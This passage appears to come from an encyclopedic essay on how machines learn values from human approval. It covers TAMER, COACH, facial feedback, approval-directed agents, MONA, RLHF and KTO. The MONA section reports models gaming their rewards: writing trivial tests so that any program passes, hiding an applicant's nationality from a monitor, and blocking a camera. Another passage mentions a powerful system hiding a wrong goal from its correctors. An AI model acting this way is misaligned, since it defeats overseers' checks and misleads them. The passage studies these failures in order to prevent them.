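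If approval is the standard of value, there is no independent truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to match. Street herself draws this conclusion, and holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's own moral attitudes. On this view, evolution helps explain why some things are valuable, much as history explains the rules of etiquette. Dale and Saad doubt that this fully protects the view from the evolutionary argument. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief on reflection if he knew everything about how it evolved. If wrongness is defined by what he would think with full information, the facts about evolution count against his belief. So the argument can still correct idealised approval, although it doesn't discredit it altogether. It can also be applied to the claim that moral facts depend on our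 attitudes, since evolution may have influenced that belief too.

A machine that learns from ratings also needs a way to respond when it meets such arguments itself. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary untrained adult would react to one, and experts disagree among themselves. They would rather have a machine that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, because people can correct the first mistake later but might not survive the second. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree.

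They also imagine a test for it, in which three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The copies receive fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral fact. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the vote to kill has to be unanimous, one refusal is enough to pass the test, so the designers could make it much easier by including a member who wouldn't approve of murder whatever the argument.

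## How does a machine learn from approval signals?

A designer who relies on people's reactions needs an algorithm that turns those reactions into behaviour. The simplest treats praise as ordinary reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an early example, Cobot, a program that learned from the people it met in an online text world. Such a learner may collect praise in ways nobody intended, like the virtual dogs that doubled back for more biscuits. Later researchers therefore looked for algorithms that treat a reaction as a judgement of what the machine has just done.

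### Predicting the next reaction

Knox and Stone's own algorithm is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It takes in a description of the situation, the action the machine took, and a number for the trainer's reaction, such as +1 for one key on a keyboard and −1 for another. From these it learns a function H(s, a), which predicts how the trainer will react if the machine takes action a in situation s. When the machine has to act, it works out H for every available action and takes the one with the highest value:

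> a = argmaxₐ H(s, a)

Suppose the household assistant finds a sheet of paper with crayon on it. It predicts a reaction of 0.2 for binning the sheet and 0 for leaving it alone, so it bins the sheet. The mother says "no", which counts as −1, so the prediction was 1.2 too high. If the assistant corrects half of each error, its prediction for binning falls by 0.6, to −0.4, and next time it leaves the sheet alone. It tries the other action without being told to experiment, because its prediction for binning is now the lower of the two. The prediction is based on features of the situation, such as crayon on paper, so the correction also applies to sheets the assistant has never seen. When the mother doesn't react at all, TAMER changes nothing, since she may be satisfied or may have left the room.

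TAMER doesn't plan ahead. A chess program has to, because the result comes only at the end of the game and the program must then work out which moves deserve the credit. Knox and Stone assume that TAMER can skip this step because an attentive trainer considers where an action is likely to lead and reacts within moments. Her reaction therefore labels the action itself as good or bad, and adding up expected future praise would count the action's consequences twice. Ignoring future praise also removes the assistant's reason to take books down so it can shelve them again, because nobody praises it for taking them down.

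People need time to react, and a fast machine may have done several other things by then. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds. TAMER divides each reaction among the recent actions according to how likely each one is to be the target. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, then

> credit for the action that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds ago = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

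For the car, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nineteen people trained the car to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth, and nine trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, slightly more than the 50 or so that *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) first reported. The best programs without a human trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they had learned nothing after 500 games. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. Trainers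 needed no technical knowledge, and the four car trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

An agent can, however, outperform the person who trains it. In an experiment from *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each played two games of the video game *Bowling* and then spent 15 minutes training an agent to play it. All nine agents matched or beat their trainers' average scores, probably because it is often easier to recognise a good throw than to make one.

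### Praise compared with what?

TAMER works best if the trainer's reaction to an action stays the same as the machine improves. Knox and Stone suspected that reactions would change, because people probably expect more from a better agent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which participants had to train to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two runs, the dog went straight through the green for some participants, avoided it by a roundabout route for others, and took the best route for the rest. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, whose labels included electric shocks and treats.

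For the first step of the third run, people who had been watching the bad dog gave average feedback of 9.8. Those who had already seen the roundabout route gave −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave −10.8. So people praised the step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call an advantage:

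> A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected future reward if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose filing a child's drawing in a folder is worth 5 to the mother, leaving it on the table is worth 4, and binning it is worth 3. Her reactions should then depend on the assistant's habits as follows.

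| What the assistant does | Worth (Q) | Reaction when it usually bins drawings (V = 3) | Reaction when it usually files them (V = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the drawing | 5 | +2 | 0 |
| Leaves it on the table | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Bins it | 3 | 0 | −2 |

She praises filing less as it becomes normal. Leaving a drawing on the table goes from earning praise to earning blame, although it is worth as much to her as before.

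The bottom row also shows where the model doesn't fit people very well. It predicts that the mother won't react when the assistant bins a drawing if the assistant always bins drawings. In the experiment, the model predicted feedback of about 0 for a dog that took the roundabout route for the third time, but people gave it −18.3. People seem to compare an action with what they hoped to see as well as with what they have come to expect.

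MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It doesn't predict anybody's reactions. It uses each reaction to adjust the policy directly:

> Δθ = α · f · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, f is the trainer's feedback, and α controls the size of each adjustment. The gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, and scolding makes it less likely. Without feedback, θ doesn't change, so the policy keeps a learned behavior after the trainer stops praising it.

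If the feedback really is the advantage, COACH improves the policy until no small change would make it better. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a version in which one reaction can adjust a whole run of recent actions. But a real trainer can't see inside the learner, so she can only estimate how good its usual behaviour is by watching it. Her signals may also be crude. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 and 1, so she can signal the direction of a change but not how much it matters.

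MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned only the three simplest, and it tended to forget. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer taught the robot to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder and to stay still when it saw the ball, rewarding it for staying still with many quick presses of a button. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying still, so the single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward.

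One of the researchers did all the training, using the strategies that COACH was designed to support. The comparison shows that weaker praise can disrupt TAMER's learning, but not that COACH would do better if an ordinary family did the training.

A drawback of COACH is that it produces only a changed policy, whereas TAMER produces an explicit prediction of what the trainer will like, which its designers can check for mistakes. And if a trainer's reactions depend on the machine's habits, a log of old reactions is poor evidence of what anyone values unless it also records what the machine was usually doing at the time. Without that record, a machine that found one "good" and one "no" for leaving drawings on the table might conclude that the mother had changed her mind.

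### Learning from faces

Trainers get tired of pressing buttons, but they keep smiling and frowning. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied whether a machine could learn from trainers' faces instead. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used TAMER to train a character in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, and the researchers kept the data from 498 of them. Everyone trained the character by pressing keys while a camera recorded their face. Some people were told that their expressions would also train the character, although only the key presses did. Some could see a leaderboard that compared their results with those of relatives or friends training beside them.

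Li and colleagues then trained a neural network on two-second clips, each centred on a keypress, to predict whether the keypress was positive or negative. They tested it on people who did not appear in the training clips. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| What participants had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Keys, and instructions to use their faces | 70% |
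| Keys and a leaderboard | 73% |
| Keys, instructions and a leaderboard | 78% |

People's faces were easier to read when they were acting or competing, so the group that behaved most naturally was the hardest to read. To test whether the character could learn from faces, the researchers replaced the keypresses in the recorded games with the network's predictions. In the first three groups, the character learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the fourth, its score reached about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the real keypresses, reduced to positive or negative.

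Even this result depended on keypresses. Every clip was centred on one, so the network never had to work out whether someone was reacting to the character or to a joke from across the room. The network also didn't learn how strong a reaction was. Strength mattered later in the games, when many trainers tried to teach the character new tricks, such as picking up mushrooms, and its score fell. The score recovered when feedback included strength, but not when feedback was reduced to plus or minus. The fall is ambiguous because mushrooms earned no points, so a character that had learned exactly what its trainer wanted could have scored worse than one that just ran to the right.

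The museum visitors knew that they were teaching, but the 17 participants in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) were told only that their reactions were being recorded for research. They watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events the participants would welcome.

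Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces next to a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored 0.21 on average, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and guessing averages 0. Only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance. A neural network trained on facial movements and head motion also ranked the objects significantly better than chance in episodes held back from its training.

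Cui and colleagues then used the network to guide the taxi live, with ten new observers. As each person watched, the program updated its estimate of which objects were good and drove accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random, and in seven the program ended up favouring an estimate that led to the best driving. Because the network received only the observer's face, they could also apply it to a robot arm sorting rubbish. When they averaged the reactions of 14 people, the network's ranking of eight of the arm's performances agreed fairly well with the true ranking, scoring 0.70 on the same kind of scale.

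These results show that faces contain usable information about whether something has gone well for the person watching, but that isn't the same as approval. An observer who winces when the taxi hits a parked car may be thinking about her pay, and Hume would not have counted that as a moral feeling. Cui and colleagues also note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that people sometimes react in anticipation of an event. Their observers only had to watch, whereas at home the mother may be frowning at her phone while the assistant files a drawing behind her, and the network cannot tell that the frown isn't about the drawing.

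Some uses of natural reactions avoid much of this problem. Li and colleagues mention robots that adjust their humour by treating an audience's laughs and smiles as reward. Laughter is close to the goal of a joke, so the machine needs to know little about why people laugh.

### Rating actions after reflection

TAMER predicts the reaction a trainer will have within about a second, while Christiano's agent Arthur predicts the rating his overseer Hugh would give on reflection. Both then take the action with the highest prediction. A goal-directed agent scores the outcomes of its actions instead:

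> choose the action a with the highest expected U(outcome of a)

The utility function U scores every possible outcome, so a designer who writes U has to decide in advance how good each one would be. The design in *Abstract approval-direction* doesn't require this, and someone who can't score every outcome may still be able to judge the next step.

Christiano compares the two designs using chess in a passage quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 21*. Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when an optimal player would choose differently, so he can't use a brilliant plan that Hugh wouldn't recognise as good. But Christiano expects mistakes in Arthur's design to do less damage. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too. A powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, and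 would have a reason to hide this from anyone who might correct it.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. In an example of Christiano's, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose instead that Hugh rates the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge will collapse, because it takes only a few extra minutes, and gives 0 only to driving onto a bridge that collapses. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

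One of the guide's readers thinks the design's main advantage is that it makes a machine extremely lazy. Such a machine might want to turn the Earth into paperclips, but "it never feels like working on it", because it cares only about how its next action will be received.

### Approval in place of planning

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned this kind of short-sightedness into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. Sometimes a single action is enough. The cases that concern them take several steps, where an early action that seems harmless makes a later reward easier to get. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

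> r(s₀, a₀) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

The first term is the reward for the present action. The rest is the reward the system can expect afterwards, with γ, a number between 0 and 1, making later rewards count for less. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It removes everything after the first term and adds a rating from an overseer:

> r(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

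The rating is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system still learns to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expected them to.

Suppose the assistant could turn the hall camera to face the wall. This earns nothing today, but it would let the assistant push clutter under the rug tomorrow and collect 10 points for a tidy hall. Sweeping the floor today earns 2 points, and tidying properly tomorrow would earn 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the two-day totals, 10 and 7, and favours turning the camera. With MONA, the mother rates each action when the assistant takes it, and her rating is added to today's points while tomorrow's are left out. She sees no use in turning the camera and gives it 0, while she gives sweeping 1. Turning the camera now totals 0 and sweeping totals 3, so the assistant sweeps. The mother doesn't need to discover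 the trick, as long as she sees no use in its first step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. The model received a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem properly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any trivial program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. The result held across ten training runs of each method.

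In another setting, a language model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality helped predict whether the loan would perform well, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in its rewritten text and use it in the decision. The last setting was a simple grid in which a program earned a reward for moving a block, and could obstruct the camera to collect the reward twice. MONA prevented the multi-step trick in all three settings. But the language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to make such tricks possible.

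The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI system. It can take as long as it needs to rate an action, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that prediction markets or whole research projects might inform the rating. Even rather inaccurate ratings worked well in their experiments. But the overseer must rate the action before seeing its results. If the mother sees tomorrow's tidy hall before she approves turning the camera, her rating again rewards the trick, and the researchers found that multi-step hacking can then return.

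MONA doesn't protect against a single action that gets undeserved approval, such as flattery. The system also still has an incentive to influence how its current action is rated, for instance by giving the overseer a persuasive but misleading explanation. And MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a system that had learned elsewhere to favor such tricks might still use them.

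Even when MONA works as intended, it can keep a program from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that leading players took for a blunder and understood to be brilliant only after the game. An overseer who shared their first impression would have rated the move badly, and a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, where an overseer can't tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or a trick. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

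## How does learning from approval differ from learning preferences?

TAMER, COACH and MONA all rely on judgements of one action at a time. In the best-known way of training language models, a rater instead reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without having to say whether either is good. Preference-based value learning infers what people value from such comparisons, or from the choices they make in ordinary life.

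### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Designers start with a language model that can follow instructions, then ask people to compare its answers. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

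> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that the rater chooses A is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, 0.73 if A's is higher by 1, and 0.95 if A's is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when she chooses A and 1.31 when she chooses the other answer, so improbable choices change the model more.

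Training the policy on these scores alone can produce ungrammatical text, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, explain. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the policy maximises

> average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ original model)

where x is the question, y is the policy's answer, KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the cost of moving. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons.

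In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as now just one part of a longer training process. RLHF mainly teaches style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while another kind of training rewards models for answers that can be verified. His examples of style include two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one telling her to stop overthinking it and the other sympathising and suggesting a quick practice run.

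### What each kind of signal leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Suppose on Monday the household assistant offers to file a child's drawing or leave it on the table, options worth rewards of 2 and 1 to the mother. On Tuesday it offers to bin another drawing or shred it, worth −1 and −2. The formula gives her a 0.73 chance of picking the better option on each day. Yet she might approve of both of Monday's options and neither of Tuesday's, and we couldn't tell this from her choices.

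Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given question changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy. But if people judge answers against a fixed reference point, the addition does change how much they value each answer.

A system that has to give some answer loses little by not knowing the level of reward, because it can still choose the best available answer even if all of them are bad. The level matters when the system could also refuse, wait or ask. A designer can recover some of this information by including "do nothing" in the comparisons and measuring the other rewards relative to it. But doing nothing isn't always acceptable. If the window is open and rain is falling on the drawings, the mother will disapprove of an assistant that just stands there.

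Approval shows whether a person thinks an action is good enough, but not how they rank the actions they approve of. If the mother gives a thumbs-up to filing the drawing and another to leaving it on the table, the assistant can't tell which she likes better. People also differ in how good something has to be before they approve of it, so the father might disapprove of an action the mother approves of, even if they agree about what it is worth.

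| What the assistant does | Worth to both parents | Mother, who approves of anything above 0 | Father, who approves of anything above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the drawing | 2 | Approves | Approves |
| Leaves it on the table | 1 | Approves | Disapproves |
| Bins it | −1 | Disapproves | Disapproves |
| Shreds it | −2 | Disapproves | Disapproves |

The parents would make the same comparisons and disagree only about what deserves praise, so their approval signals conflict over leaving the drawing on the table. A machine that pooled the signals might wrongly infer that they disagree about drawings.

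Approval can still reveal some of the lost order if people are a little inconsistent. If the mother's chance of approving follows the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, with her threshold at 0, she approves of filing 88% of the time and of leaving the drawing out 73% of the time. But the assistant would need many reactions to estimate those percentages, while a single comparison already favours filing.

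### Training on a single thumb

Comparisons are also relatively scarce and expensive to collect. A company whose users rate answers with a thumbs up or down has plenty of approval signals, but RLHF and DPO can't use them directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) for such data. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed in prospect theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

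KTO needs one answer and a label saying whether it was desirable. It first works out how much more likely the answer has become during training:

> r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the original model. KTO compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is the average of r over the answers the policy itself would give. With equal weight on good and bad examples, which is the default, the value of an answer is

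> σ(β(r − z₀)) if people found it desirable, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they did not

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and training increases this value. Suppose an answer has become twice as likely, so r is 0.69, while z₀ is 0.2 and β is 1. If it got a thumbs-up its value is 0.62, and training makes it likelier still. If it got a thumbs-down its value is 0.38, and training makes it less likely. A policy that makes liked answers more likely in a clumsy way, along with many others, also raises z₀ and gains nothing, so it has to find what is particular to the answers people liked.

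In one experiment, the same model scored 40.0 on a set of mathematical problems after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. In another, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples. When they kept only one answer to each question, KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time and DPO's 60%, but the margins of error overlap. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since applied KTO to another type of language model.

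But Ethayarajh and colleagues derived every label in these experiments from an existing comparison, not from a thumbs up or down. They counted the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. Applied to Tuesday's pair of options, this assumption would label binning the drawing as desirable. The experiments are good evidence that a system can learn from single labels, but they don't test whether real approval contains information that comparisons lack. KTO also takes its reference point from the policy's own answers, so it never estimates the mother's or the father's threshold.

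### One hidden reward behind every reaction

A designer may not have to choose between the two kinds of signal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons, approval, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as evidence about one hidden reward function, which scores whole courses of action. They model whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for something the robot could do:

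> P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The person picks option c, and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that c stands for. The sum runs over all the options she had, and β is higher the more reliably she picks the best one. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in rewards multiplied by β.

| What the mother does | What else she could have done | What the assistant infers |
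|---|---|---|
| Chooses "file it" over "bin it" | Chosen "bin it" | Filing is at least as good as binning |
| Pushes its arm towards the folder | Pushed it some other way | The corrected movement is at least as good as the others |
| Switches it off | Let it carry on | Stopping here is at least as good as carrying on |
| Says "no" | Said "good" | What she expected is at least as good as what it did |

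Because the person may have chosen badly, each inference is only probable. The assistant starts with a range of possible reward functions and, after each reaction, gives more weight to those that made the reaction likely. It can also learn from actions people didn't intend as feedback. If a carpet shows no footprints, for example, people have probably avoided walking on it. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later.

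Their treatment of "no" follows from the finding that people reward and punish relative to what they expect. It makes approval a comparison with an option that the machine can't see. The mother's "good" on Monday would then mean only that the assistant did at least as well as she expected, so approval would not reveal the level after all. But MacGlashan's participants kept punishing a mediocre route even after they had come to expect it, so real approval may still carry some information about the level.

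A sentimentalist would object that this puts the reward before the reaction. In the formula, the mother already has a reward function and says "no" because that option scores well on it. Hume thought that when we disapprove of a murder, there is no further fact for us to report. People also don't usually choose a frown from a set of options. Clarke would agree that reactions are evidence of something else, but he would deny that it is the reacting person's reward function.

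The sentimentalist could keep the mathematics by letting r stand for idealised approval, for instance what the mother would approve of if she set aside her own interests. Her sharp "no" would then be fallible evidence of her considered view. But β models her mistakes as random, and Hume wanted to correct systematic ones, such as a mother siding with her own son in every fight. More reactions from her would only increase the probability the machine assigns to the wrong answer.

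### Values or mistakes?

Any method that infers values from behaviour needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour itself can't supply it. Armstrong sets out the argument in a post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. He divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, well or badly. Suppose a woman takes a drawing out of the bin. All of these descriptions fit:

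- She values the drawing and acts fairly sensibly, with occasional lapses.
- She is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what she does at every moment.
- She wants the drawing destroyed, and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.

We could extend each description to cover everything she will ever do, so observing her further wouldn't eliminate any of them. Armstrong shows that choosing the simplest description doesn't help either, where a description's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute her behaviour from the sensible description, and another short program can write the perfectly rational or the valueless description from that behaviour. The absurd descriptions are therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible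 one, and may be simpler.

Armstrong's main illustration is an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses button X, after which the agent presses a different one. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery, like releasing the agent from tiresome social obligations, or like changing what it enjoys. One reader replies that his pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and that nobody asks what a pen values. The complaint about the illustration is fair, but people do behave differently under pressure, and it is often unclear which behaviour expresses their values.

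Armstrong's result also covers people's approval of their own choices, because expressions of approval are behaviour too. Another reader imagines someone who can eat a cupcake or a cricket. At first he eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time he reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. It would be perverse to say that he prefers crickets, but a person who smiled when things went badly for him would look the same.

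Approval helps if the designer assumes that it tracks value better than choice does. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming that people are perfectly rational, and it fits cases like Lewis's smoker, who wishes he had no taste for cigarettes. For someone who takes idealised approval as the standard of value, it makes no sense to say that a person values what he would disapprove of under the right conditions. But she still has to infer what he would approve of under those conditions from his behaviour alone.

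In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. On this assumption, a commuter who takes her usual road on a day it is closed is saving herself the effort of planning, and we needn't conclude that she likes traffic jams. The assumption counts against interpreting someone as always defeating her own purposes, and it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. They claim only that it may avoid the problem, and they choose it partly because it makes sense of people as rational creatures. Like the assumption about approval, it comes from the designer, not from the data.

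Phil Goetz argues in *Ethics is not geometry* that we can't always tell a bias from a value. He repeats a story, which may not be true, about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured on conditioned behaviour. The students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that became a bias when he kept standing there the next semester.

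The professor had learned from approval signals without noticing. Once he knows this, we could ask him what he thinks of the habit. He might laugh and go back to pacing, or say that he would rather stand wherever the students stay awake. Either response would give us some reason to decide whether the habit reflects a preference, but if he has no opinion, asking him won't help us classify it.

Goetz's other cases are harder. People who use birth control defeat the evolutionary purpose of sex, and we don't say this is a mistake. By the same reasoning, he says, our liking for fat, sugar and salt is a true value even when it ruins our nutrition. But many people wish they liked sugar less, while people who use birth control seldom wish they didn't. Whether people approve of their own choices can therefore separate their values from their biases, though the division won't be the same for everyone.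 Goetz points out that Catholics reject contraception because they think the underlying purpose of sex should prevail.

### What raters expect the machine to do

People's comparisons also depend on their beliefs, including beliefs about the machine. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a quicker one along the edge of a cliff and a slower one well away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training on her preference produces a car that drives slightly worse than she expected, it may go over the edge.

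Under simplified conditions, if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained policy provably loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce total reward by as much as 10.

They also trained a program to cross a grid with cliffs, using simulated raters. When the program made random moves half the time, it scored an average of −8.5 if its raters assumed it never moved at random and −7.4 if they knew the true rate. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it averaged 3.1 with raters who overestimated its reliability and 1.5 with raters who estimated it correctly.

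In one study, human raters compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of a car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group. Those who had watched the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

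Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so there is no reason to think that the groups cared differently about pedestrians. Yet a reward model that used only what happened in the clips would assign caution a higher value for one group than for another. Approval can also differ when values don't. A mother may approve when a steady assistant picks up a glass vase but scold a clumsy one for doing the same, because she expects the clumsy one to drop it. MONA's overseer also has to make a forecast, since the overseer rates how much an action will help later.

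Showing raters how the machine currently behaves should make their expectations more accurate. Dandekar and colleagues warn that the examples must be representative, because a company could steer people's preferences by showing them only the machine's best or worst driving.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences have a more basic problem than mistaken beliefs. On their view, a preference is only a ranking of one option above another, which people construct from their reasons and values. The mother may prefer filing the drawing to binning it because her child made it, because it is pretty, or because the grandmother who asked for it is coming on Sunday. Her preference is the same in each case, but her reason affects what she would want done with an ugly drawing.

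In their model, a person evaluates her options by each value that matters to her, combines the results if she can, and then chooses. A reward function represents only the combined result, and sometimes there isn't one. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equal.

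The Bradley-Terry formula can represent someone torn between emigrating and staying only as a probability of 0.5, the same probability it gives two equally good sandwiches. If the sandwiches are equally good, adding a free drink to one should settle the choice, but a slightly higher salary abroad may leave the would-be emigrant just as torn. Approval is the better signal here because she can say that either decision would be acceptable, or that neither would, without ranking them.

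A defender of RLHF could reply that a reward model can infer people's reasons on its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of words such as "helpful", and a reward model built from a language model would inherit this knowledge. That is a good answer to the complaint that helpfulness is too complicated for a reward function to represent. But neither this knowledge nor a bare thumbs-up is enough to identify which of the mother's possible reasons was the real one.

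Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. On this view, preferences are at best a proxy for norms and reasons. This is plausible for some of the data companies collect. If a company tells a rater to choose the less harmful of two answers, she may pick a polite refusal that would annoy her as a user. She has applied a norm, but training would treat her choice as her overall preference. The view is less convincing for matters of taste. If someone likes short emails, there may be no norm or further reason behind the preference.

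They also point out that the standard theory of rational choice says how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. A man who wants his neighbour's children to go hungry can have consistent preferences. A good assistant presumably wouldn't help him, and a norm against doing so would solve this problem. But if the norm has authority because people agreed to it, its authority still comes from approval, now of rules instead of actions, and Clarke would ask whether people were right to agree.

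### Can preference data yield an "ought"?

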